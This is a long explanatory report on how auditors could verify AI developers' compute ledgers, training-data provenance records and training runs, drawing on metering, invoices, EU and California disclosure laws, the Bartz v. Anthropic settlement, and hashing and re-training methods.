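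Suppose every chip in the example is an H100 that draws 600 watts when busy and 100 when idle. The 91 million logged hours would use 54.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the 6 million idle hours would use 0.6. The unexplained hours would add 0.3 gigawatt-hours if the chips were idle and 1.8 if they were busy, a difference of 1.5 in a total of about 56. An auditor with one electricity bill for the whole site couldn't reliably tell which was true, because the total would fall by about the same amount if the busy chips averaged 584 watts instead of 600. Cooling and other equipment would add uncertainty.

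Meters on individual servers give much better evidence. A server that the company lists as idle should draw about a sixth of its working power, a difference that even a crude meter can detect. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with meters on the units that distribute power to each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and video cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and could compare the readings with the heat that the cooling system removes. Finer measurements cost more. A few standard meters are enough for a whole data centre, but measuring each chip precisely may require design changes to thousands of servers.

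Baker and colleagues also consider going from power to arithmetic. In simplified form, the calculation is:

operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P(t) is the power the chips draw at time t, and E(t) is their efficiency, the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. Multiplying the two gives operations per second, and the integral adds these up over the period. Power is easy to measure, but efficiency depends on the kind of arithmetic, how often the chips fetch data from memory, their clock speed and their temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could model efficiency with small error bars for a given type of work, but the verifier would first need to know the type.

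Another method is to use the hardware formula with the highest utilisation a good engineer could have reached. The verifier assumes high utilisation so that a developer can't gain hidden compute by running its chips more efficiently than expected, but this can make an honest developer appear to be hiding compute. If the verifier assumed 50% and the chips reached 40%, about 3 × 10^25 FLOP would seem to be unaccounted for across the 91 million logged hours, more than seven times what the unexplained hours could have produced. An auditor would do better to reconcile the hours first and convert only the unexplained hours into FLOP.

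Checking total hours can miss unlisted work, though. If a job could have finished in 50 hours and the ledger lists 72, the total still balances, but the chips had 22 hours for something else. Re-running part of the job can show how long it should have taken.

Electrical signals may also help show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program that had learned only those patterns then flagged nearly all the disguised training. The method failed when the recordings of permitted work were incomplete or included training, so the verifier has to control how they are made. The result is promising, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and a fleet of 45,300 would be a much larger test.

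### What payments can confirm

Cloud providers' invoices are some of the best outside evidence about rented compute because providers bill by the chip-hour, do their own metering and want to charge for every hour. If the invoices total 40 million chip-hours and the ledger records 37 million on rented chips, the developer has to explain the difference. But many contracts charge for reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it, so the invoices may support the ledger's capacity figure while revealing little about how busy the chips were.

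Published accounts are further removed from the chips, as shown by the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, ahead of its first public share sale. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The figure was $2.33 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) calls compute the company's biggest expense. Both figures combine spending on chips, data centres and power.

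Running Claude for paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) concludes that serving them took at most 27% of the compute bill. It estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more, and that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, went to training, research and internal use.

The filing lists the main suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, so an auditor could ask them about deliveries. If the ledger implied only a tenth of the reported spending, the developer would need to explain the gap. Anthropic records the expense "as compute becomes available to us", so the auditor should compare it with the total capacity available, including idle chips, rather than with the logged hours.

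Converting Anthropic's spending into chip-hours is much less reliable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and doesn't disclose how many it has of each. Prices also change. Sacra, a company that publishes research on private firms, puts compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter at $9.863 billion, more than in all of the first half. Anthropic attributed a fall in its margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more per unit. The bill therefore rose faster than the amount of computing, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

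Payment records are weakest as evidence of what the compute was used for. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so no supplier sends a separate invoice for training. Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it divides the bill between customers and research. The method presumably relies on internal records of which jobs ran where. If so, a ledger that also showed 27% for paying customers would match because both figures came from the same records, much as the two compute formulas agree when the utilisation figure comes from one of them. An auditor would have to find out how the company made the split before treating it as independent evidence.

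Accounting categories also differ from the ones a regulator might want. The cost of serving paying customers excludes the cost of serving free users, which a ledger would naturally list under serving. Research spending covers both safety work and work on more capable models. Even perfect accounts could confirm that Anthropic spent billions of dollars on research compute without showing whether it had slowed down.

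### The VCAD proposal

The verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is meant to supply that missing breakdown. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, made the case for it on 10 November 2026. A week later two colleagues there, Dean and Larsen, published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which gives a procedure that a company could follow.

The company logs every workload in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type and time window. For research, it also records the owner, the code and the datasets. For inference (running a finished model), it records the model, the account that sent the request, the number of tokens and whether the output later goes into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to.

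Each research job has links to the jobs it started and to the AI agent that launched it, if there was one. These links should help an auditor find some omissions using the ledger alone, because an entry may point to a job that isn't there. But if a whole chain of jobs went unlogged, no entry would point to the missing ones.

Staff convert the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and the company publishes the ratios. The ratio can change the result even when every log is correct. Suppose a company used 40 million hours on H100s for research and 20 million on newer chips for customers. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research is 50% of the total. If it counts as three, research is 40%. A company that wanted its research to look slower could choose the higher ratio, so the auditor needs to test the ratio and check that it stays the same from one report to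 the next.

AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training stronger models, running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and using AI internally for any of these.

The company estimates its idle time, the chip-hours that went unused because chips were switched off, waiting as spares or not yet in service. An estimate is reasonable for the company's own planning, but an auditor needs as much evidence for idle time as for any other line in the ledger, as the 100-million-hour example shows.

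The company might publish its allocation every two weeks. Along with the percentages, it would describe its method, give an estimated error rate, and list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. In the example fleet, the 3 million unexplained hours would belong among the unresolved discrepancies, and counting them as idle time would make the report neater but less honest.

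A third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where misreporting carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves. Executives could still lie, and staff could conspire without their knowledge.

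The proposal includes an example of what a company might publish:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The caption in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. The website also gives capabilities work a total of 66%, which is the 64% plus the 2%. An inconsistency of this size would mislead nobody in an illustration, but an auditor would ask the company to fix it in a published disclosure.

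### The estimate of 6% error

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to shift work into categories that don't count. They are most worried about work on other companies' computers and capabilities work labeled as something else, because both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Staff who know which label their managers prefer may apply it to borderline projects. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state that the company has done neither, which would give the auditor a definite claim to test.

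They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. In their one-line summary of the estimate, they don't state what the 6% is a percentage of, which makes a large difference. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15% on capabilities work. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. In the example fleet, that would be 6 million extra H100-hours, enough for a run of about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the error is 6% of the capabilities figure itself, the true share would be at most about 16%, or 900,000 extra hours.

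The 6% is a forecast about an auditing system that nobody has built, so it isn't a measured error rate on either reading. Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and that they aren't very confident in any single detail. A trial on one company's records would give a better estimate if the auditor could compare the classifications with independent reviewers' decisions after reading the code.

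### Where capabilities research ends

The usual objection to a disclosure like this is that nobody can draw a clear line between capabilities research and other research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful, and better tools for finding faults in a model help engineers train the next one. Two careful auditors could read the same project file and disagree without either making a demonstrable error.

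Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that edge cases are common. They argue that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large gains in capabilities with compute it labels as something else. Their broad category helps prevent this because it counts mixed projects as capabilities work, so a company can't exempt one by pointing to its safety benefits.

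The reply works better for the example in the table above than for a company that has slowed down. Other research takes only 4% of compute in the table, so if all of it were really capabilities work, the true capabilities share would be 70% instead of 66%. But in Larsen and Dean's allocation after a slowdown, capabilities work falls to 20% and other research rises to 11%. Reclassifying all of that 11% would give 31%, more than half as much again as the company reported. The unclear boundary between the two categories can therefore distort the figure most when a company claims to be holding back, which is when outsiders most need it.

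"Large gains" is also difficult to audit, because the benefit of research may not appear until someone builds on it months later. An auditor could more easily apply a cruder written rule, such as counting any job as capabilities work if its code or data later enters a frontier training run. Such a rule would misclassify some projects, but two auditors would usually misclassify them in the same way.

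The AI Futures Project's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. It proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors got free. The auditor would only have to check that the work was public, which is far easier than judging its purpose. The drawback is that companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The proposal is to start with about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% if the arrangement works.

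## Checking training-data records

An auditor can check much of a data provenance record against stored files, crawler logs and contracts. But some of the most important entries are legal opinions, which are harder to check this way. Records of chip-hours rarely present this problem.

### What a record should hold

The home-repair forum entry shown earlier doesn't include what the company later removed or which models were trained on the data, both of which an auditor would want to know. The table adds this information, again with invented details, and separates what an auditor can check from what somebody has to decide.

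| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and method | Public posts, the company's own crawler | The crawler's log shows requests to the forum | Whether posts behind a free login are public |
| Dates | 3 to 9 March 2026 | The times in the log | Usually nothing |
| Legal basis | Site's terms of use, copy on file | The copy matches the terms in force on 3 March | Whether those terms allow training |
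| Volume | 41 gigabytes, 28 after filtering | The size of the stored files | Usually nothing |
| Filters | Duplicates, email addresses and phone numbers removed | A search of the filtered text finds none | Whether a username is personal data too |
| Removals | 31 posts, on 2 June 2026, at their writers' request | The posts are missing from the current copy | Whether that is enough once a model has trained on them |
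| Models | Two, both in pre-training | The files that each training job read | Whether a third model used the forum if it learned from the output of the first two |

Licences need the most care. Suppose a 2021 contract lets an AI developer use a news publisher's archive for "research and product development". An auditor can confirm that the contract exists, that the right people signed it and that the stored articles are the ones it covers. Whether those words cover training a commercial chatbot is a legal question on which competent lawyers could disagree. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) warns that even a dataset that anyone can download may come with conditions, including a ban on training.

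An entry that reads only "licensed for training: yes" mixes the contract's wording with someone's interpretation of it. A better entry would record the wording, the company's interpretation and the name of the lawyer who gave it. An auditor could then check the wording against the contract and confirm that the lawyer gave the advice, without agreeing with it. If the criteria require only the company's position at the time, a later court ruling against the company wouldn't make an honest entry a misstatement.

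### What the EU requires developers to publish

The public sees far less than an auditor would. Under the AI Act, every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The Commission's template requires different amounts of detail for different kinds of data:

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
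|---|---|
| All training data | The size of the text, images, audio and video, each within one of three ranges; types of content; languages; latest collection date |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the developer has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
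| Pages the developer scraped | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the months of collection; the types of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The developer must also describe how it removes illegal content and how it respects opt-outs, which rightsholders use to keep their work out of text and data mining.

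An auditor would learn very little from some of these entries. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The example model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be in the top range, and so would one trained on 60 trillion. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 150 billion, so the developer would not have to name a dataset of 140 billion.

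The domain list has a similar gap. A developer whose crawler collected text from 2 million domains lists 200,000 of them. A blogger whose site is among the other 1.8 million can't learn from the list whether the company used it. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions on request, but they don't have to. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or article was in the data.

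The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine developers for breaching this duty too, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office's first formal requests to leading developers, on 24 August 2026, were about their security practices, Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up*.

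Compliance started slowly. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four documents labeled as public summaries, none of them from the largest developers. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), graded these and a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4 on 242 checks drawn from the template. Each check was scored as met, partly met or not met and weighted by importance. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, did best, with an A for transparency. The Phi-4 file got a D, and its answer on whether public data went into training was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

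By August there were many more summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives typical grades of C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used. It also found that no developer listed the domains it had scraped, and that some, including Mistral, left out their crawlers' names. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, an omission that may be permissible if Sol is built on Luna.

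The reviewers graded the documents rather than the data behind them, so a detailed but false summary could get a good grade. An auditor with access to the full provenance record could fill in the template independently and compare the result with what the company published.

Developers give regulators a fuller account in private. The AI Act requires them to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and the EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for it. The form covers the types, origins and amount of training data, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the form is in the transparency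 chapter. Companies that didn't sign still have to keep the documentation.

### California's AB 2013

California has required a public summary since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, which AB 2013 added, a developer must post it before making a generative AI system available to Californians, and the duty reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics:

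- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges are enough
- the types of data
- whether any of it is protected by intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
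- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The list is longer than the EU's in some respects, but the statute requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed it must be. The law firm ECJ notes that this phrase replaced a more burdensome one, a "description of each dataset". It asks whether a list of sources would be enough if it didn't show which owner supplied which dataset. Until a court or the state clarifies this, an auditor can check whether a summary is true but can't say with much confidence whether it complies.

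The first training-data summaries published under California's statute were broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. An auditor's confirmation would add little, because a statement that general is hard to get wrong.

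xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that AB 2013 compels it to speak, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He still saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires more than that.

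The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, though one asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law, AB 2013, remains in force. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

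### Testing in both directions

As with the compute ledger, an auditor finds false entries by starting with the record and looking for the data it describes, which financial auditors call vouching. For the home-repair forum, the crawler's log should contain requests to the site between 3 and 9 March, and the raw copy should be 41 gigabytes. Running the company's filters on that copy again should leave the same 28 gigabytes that the models trained on. If the folder holds posts from a car-repair forum instead, the entry is false.

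To find datasets that nobody recorded, the auditor starts from the stored data and looks for a matching entry in the record. Financial auditors call this tracing. For example, the auditor might pick a random passage from the files that a training job read. If the passage comes from a cookbook and no entry covers cookbooks, the record is incomplete.

The auditor can also start from the compute ledger. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would list the datasets used in each research job, and software could compare that list with the provenance record. Suppose the ledger shows training jobs reading 212 datasets and the record has 200. Nine of the 12 extra datasets are copies under new names, and the other three have no entry. The auditor would then ask who added those three and what they contain.

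Tracing works only if the auditor chooses where to look. If staff prepare a folder for the audit, they may use the record to decide what goes in, so they can leave out unrecorded data even by accident. A list from the storage system is better evidence, but it doesn't cover data deleted after training, and unless the developer has cryptographic proof of which data the run used, the auditor may have only the training job's settings and logs to go on.

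### Where the trail breaks

Web pages change, so an auditor who visits the forum in December won't see what the crawler collected in March. Members will have edited or deleted posts, and the site may have rewritten its terms. The company therefore needs to keep its own copy, with the time of collection and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. An outside archive is even better evidence. Common Crawl publishes dated versions, so if a developer names the version it used, anyone can look up the pages in it. This is why the AI Accountability Lab objects to summaries that omit the version.

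**Datasets built from datasets.** Developers often download collections that other people have assembled from smaller datasets, each with its own sources and licence. A company might record such a collection as a single entry when an auditor needs hundreds. Flan, a popular collection, contains 450 datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the original sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging, and volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to recover them. Combining datasets can also create licence conflicts. Some licences require anything built from the data to carry the same licence, so if a collection includes two different licences of this kind, it may be impossible to comply with both.

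Companies delete data to save space, to honour a request or because a court orders it. The auditor then has nothing to compare with the training-data record. If the company lists the files with their sizes, hashes and dates before deleting them, some of the evidence survives. If another copy turns up, the auditor can compare hashes to check whether it is the same file. A list that staff write from memory afterwards is much weaker evidence.

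**Synthetic data.** An entry that reads "generated by our own model, June 2026" may be true but still omit where the material originally came from. Suppose a company trains one model on the news archive, has it write summaries of the articles, and trains a second model on the summaries. The second model's record might not mention the publisher. The Commission's template partly addresses this by requiring developers to name the models that generated the data and link to those models' own summaries where available. If a generating model isn't on the market, developers must describe its training data in general terms, as far as they know it and where people need the information to exercise their rights.

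An auditor has to follow the same route, from the generated text to the model that wrote it and then to that model's provenance record. If another company owns the model, the auditor probably can't trace the data any further. The template also doesn't count existing data as synthetic when AI is used to clean or enrich it. Developers might reasonably disagree about whether a model that rewrites a badly written web page is cleaning data or generating it.

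### Licences in 1,858 datasets

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, tested how reliable licence labels were. Mahari and colleagues examined 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning models. Experts chose the collections for their popularity, so they aren't a random sample. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself. They sorted the results into four categories (commercial use allowed, non-commercial use, academic use only, and unspecified) and compared them with the labels on three websites where developers find data.

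The researchers found no licence for 31% of the datasets, whereas the websites listed none for around 70%. The paper's table of counts makes it possible to calculate how often the labels were wrong in more than one way:

| Website | No licence listed | Category differs, all datasets | Category differs, where the website and the researchers both give a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 57% | 14% |
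| Hugging Face | 69% | 65% | 34% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 46% | 7% |

The abstract reports error rates above 50%, but the rates are that high only if one counts as errors either missing labels or labels on datasets for which the researchers found no licence. Both choices are defensible, but a careful developer will look for the licence if the label is missing and may not if the label is wrong.

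Most of the wrong labels were too permissive. Both Hugging Face and the researchers listed a licence for 394 datasets. The listed licences differed for 134 of these, and Hugging Face's was the more permissive in 124 cases. A company that copied the labels into its provenance record would therefore have tended to overstate its rights. Mahari and colleagues think that people often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

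These figures describe public fine-tuning datasets three years ago, so they aren't an error rate for AI developers' own records. A company with lawyers may have done its own checks. The researchers' categories also involve judgement. For example, they treated data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competing models, but people dispute whether those terms bind those who got the data from someone else. The 2026 reviews of EU summaries measure how much developers disclose, so they don't update these figures.

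### Errors by source and by token

An error rate also depends on what the auditor counts. Suppose a corpus (the whole body of training text) has 200 sources and 15 trillion tokens, and the auditor finds one wrong field in the entry for each of four sources. Three of these sources hold 10 billion tokens each, and the fourth is a web scrape of 2.97 trillion. The entries with errors cover 2% of the sources but 20% of the tokens.

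| Unit | Affected | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, with seven for each source | 4 | 1,400 | 0.3% |
| Source | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Token in the corpus | 3 trillion | 15 trillion | 20% |
| Token processed in training, if the model sees the web scrape twice | 5.97 trillion | 17.97 trillion | 33% |

All four rates describe the same four mistakes. A company could truthfully publish 0.3% and a critic 33%, so a rate is almost meaningless without its unit. If two companies both report 2% but one counts sources and the other counts tokens, their rates are not comparable.

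The error rate can also be higher by source than by token. If 60 small sources had wrong entries and held 2.5 billion tokens each, the error rate would be 30% by source and only 1% by token. That pattern suggests careless record-keeping across the company, whereas a single wrong entry for the web scrape may be one person's mistake.

The right unit for an error rate depends on who will use it. Someone who wants to know what shaped the model will probably care about tokens. A publisher will care about works, since a million-word archive matters to its owner even if it is a tiny part of the corpus. A regulator checking whether staff followed the rules may prefer entries. Some errors matter however few tokens they affect, such as one involving a small folder of illegal images.

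An error rate of 20% by token means that 20% of the text comes from sources with at least one wrong entry. Readers can also be misled into thinking that 20% of the text is unlawful or unsuitable, when the error in the web scrape might only be a wrong collection date. An auditor can avoid this confusion by giving a separate rate for each field, such as "Entries for 2% of sources, holding 20% of tokens, have the wrong collection date."

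### How Anthropic got its books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the outcome depended on how the company had acquired its data. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued in 2024 over the use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that Anthropic had violated the writers' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. He did not object to the books that the company had bought and scanned, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

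Anthropic settled before a trial that could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The company will pay $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers have filed claims for about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

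A provenance record needs a separate entry for each copy of a work, with the date and method of acquisition, rather than one entry per title. If a company downloaded a pirated copy of a novel and later bought and scanned the same novel, the two files could contain identical text but differ in legal status.

The record also has to cover more than training data. Alsup objected to a library of books that Anthropic would not necessarily use for training. The EU summary and AB 2013 both concern data used to build a model, so a company could meet either requirement without mentioning such a library. An auditor who traced only the files that training jobs had read would also miss it.

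The case is less useful for predicting what the law will require of other companies. One district judge issued a ruling and then the parties settled, while dozens of similar lawsuits against AI developers continue, including some from authors who opted out of this one. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, so anyone who later wants to check what was in the library will have to rely on the lists and logs that survive.

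## Technical evidence that a training run matched its records

When only lists and logs survive, an auditor needs to know that nobody has rewritten them, but nearly all of them come from the developer's own systems. Several techniques reduce the auditor's reliance on those systems. The developer can deposit digital fingerprints of its records with an outsider as it makes them, and the auditor can re-run parts of the training. Monitoring devices and mathematical proofs may eventually let an auditor check a run without seeing any secrets. Depositing fingerprints is cheap and any developer could start now, but the other techniques are still being researched.

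### Fingerprints deposited in advance

The fingerprint is a hash, the same kind of code that shows whether a stored dataset has changed. A developer that sends an auditor the hash of its compute ledger every night commits to that version of the ledger. It can keep the ledger secret but can't quietly change it later. Suppose the ledger for 17 August lists job 0814-0317 as training. If someone relabels the job in October as customer service, the ledger will no longer match the August hash. To correct an honest mistake, staff should add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place.

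A single hash can cover a million entries. Software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root of a Merkle tree. To let the auditor check one job's entry without seeing the others, the developer shows that entry and about 20 other hashes, which are enough to recompute the root.

For a training run, the developer would commit its code and settings, the data in the order the model reads it, the starting weights (the initial values of the parameters) and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The timing matters because a hash that the developer deposits a year after the run shows only that the record hasn't changed since then. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes that the developer publish hashes of everything except the checkpoints before training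 starts. In the system tested in *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits checkpoints at the end of each epoch, or pass through the data.

Even hashing a record early doesn't make it accurate. If staff entered the wrong purpose for a job on the day it ran, the hash will match the incorrect record.

### Re-running part of the training

To test whether the recorded data and settings really produced the model, an auditor can repeat some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called a procedure for this "proof-of-training-data". It has five steps:

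1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, as most do anyway for large models.
3. Afterwards, it gives the auditor a transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor runs a cheap test on every segment between checkpoints to see whether the model had just trained on the data listed there.
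5. The auditor re-trains a few segments from their saved starting points and compares each result with the next checkpoint.

The low-compute test works because models briefly memorise the text they have just been trained on. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as the model's average error on text it was not trained on, minus its error on a particular passage. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, memorisation of a passage peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then faded. The test also gives an upper bound on how much of the listed data a developer skipped. Suppose 10% of passages outside the training data fall below a certain level of memorisation, and 4% of the listed passages do too. Skipped passages should fall below that level at the same 10% rate, so the developer skipped at most about 40% of the list.

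For the re-training step, the auditor calculates:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ is the developer's next checkpoint, and Ŵ is the checkpoint from the auditor's run. The double bars mean distance, with every parameter treated as a coordinate. If both runs moved the weights by 50 units and finished 1 unit apart, the error is 2%.

In the example run on 15 trillion tokens, 1,500 checkpoints would divide training into segments of 10 billion tokens. Re-running one segment would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 4,200 H100-hours, so re-running ten would take 0.7% of the original run's compute. Storage may be a bigger burden, because 1,500 copies of the weights alone would fill 300 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. In the SciCheck system, the auditor draws segments after each epoch's commitment and the trainer then deletes the rest,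 which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

A successful re-run supports the data records by showing that the listed data, in the listed order, produced the change in the model, and it supports the compute records by confirming the number of tokens per step that goes into 6 × P × D. It can't show that the developer did no other training, so the auditor also reconciles the ledger with the fleet's capacity. Choi and colleagues accept that a check that uses so little compute will almost certainly miss a false list that differs from the true one in only a few items, so it couldn't assure a novelist that her book was absent. Researchers have found ways to get false records past earlier versions of several of these checks, so an auditor shouldn't rely on any one alone.

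### Why an honest re-run can differ

Chips round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different chips divide up a calculation differently and wait different lengths of time for data from memory, so they add the same numbers in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last.

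Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip. They used the same software, seed and data order, with settings that make each type of chip produce the same results every time. The three models still ranged in accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7% and gave different scores to the same picture.

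In their solution, the developer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Rounding removes most of the differences, but occasionally two nearly equal results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. With this method, every pair of chips produced exactly the same weights. An auditor can then compare the final hashes and, if they differ, search the Merkle tree for the step where the runs diverged, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints.

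Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For a language model with 117 million parameters, the rounding logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step. The overhead would probably be higher in a frontier run, because developers get much of their speed from 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many chips to future work.

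An auditor who uses the same type of chip as the developer can avoid much of this if the developer trained with repeatable settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that such settings slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. A developer that wants others to be able to check its runs should also record the chip type, the software versions and how it divided the work between chips.

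### Setting a tolerance before the test

If an exact match isn't practical, the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. They should set this tolerance before they see the result, because otherwise they could choose one that passes or fails the developer as they please.

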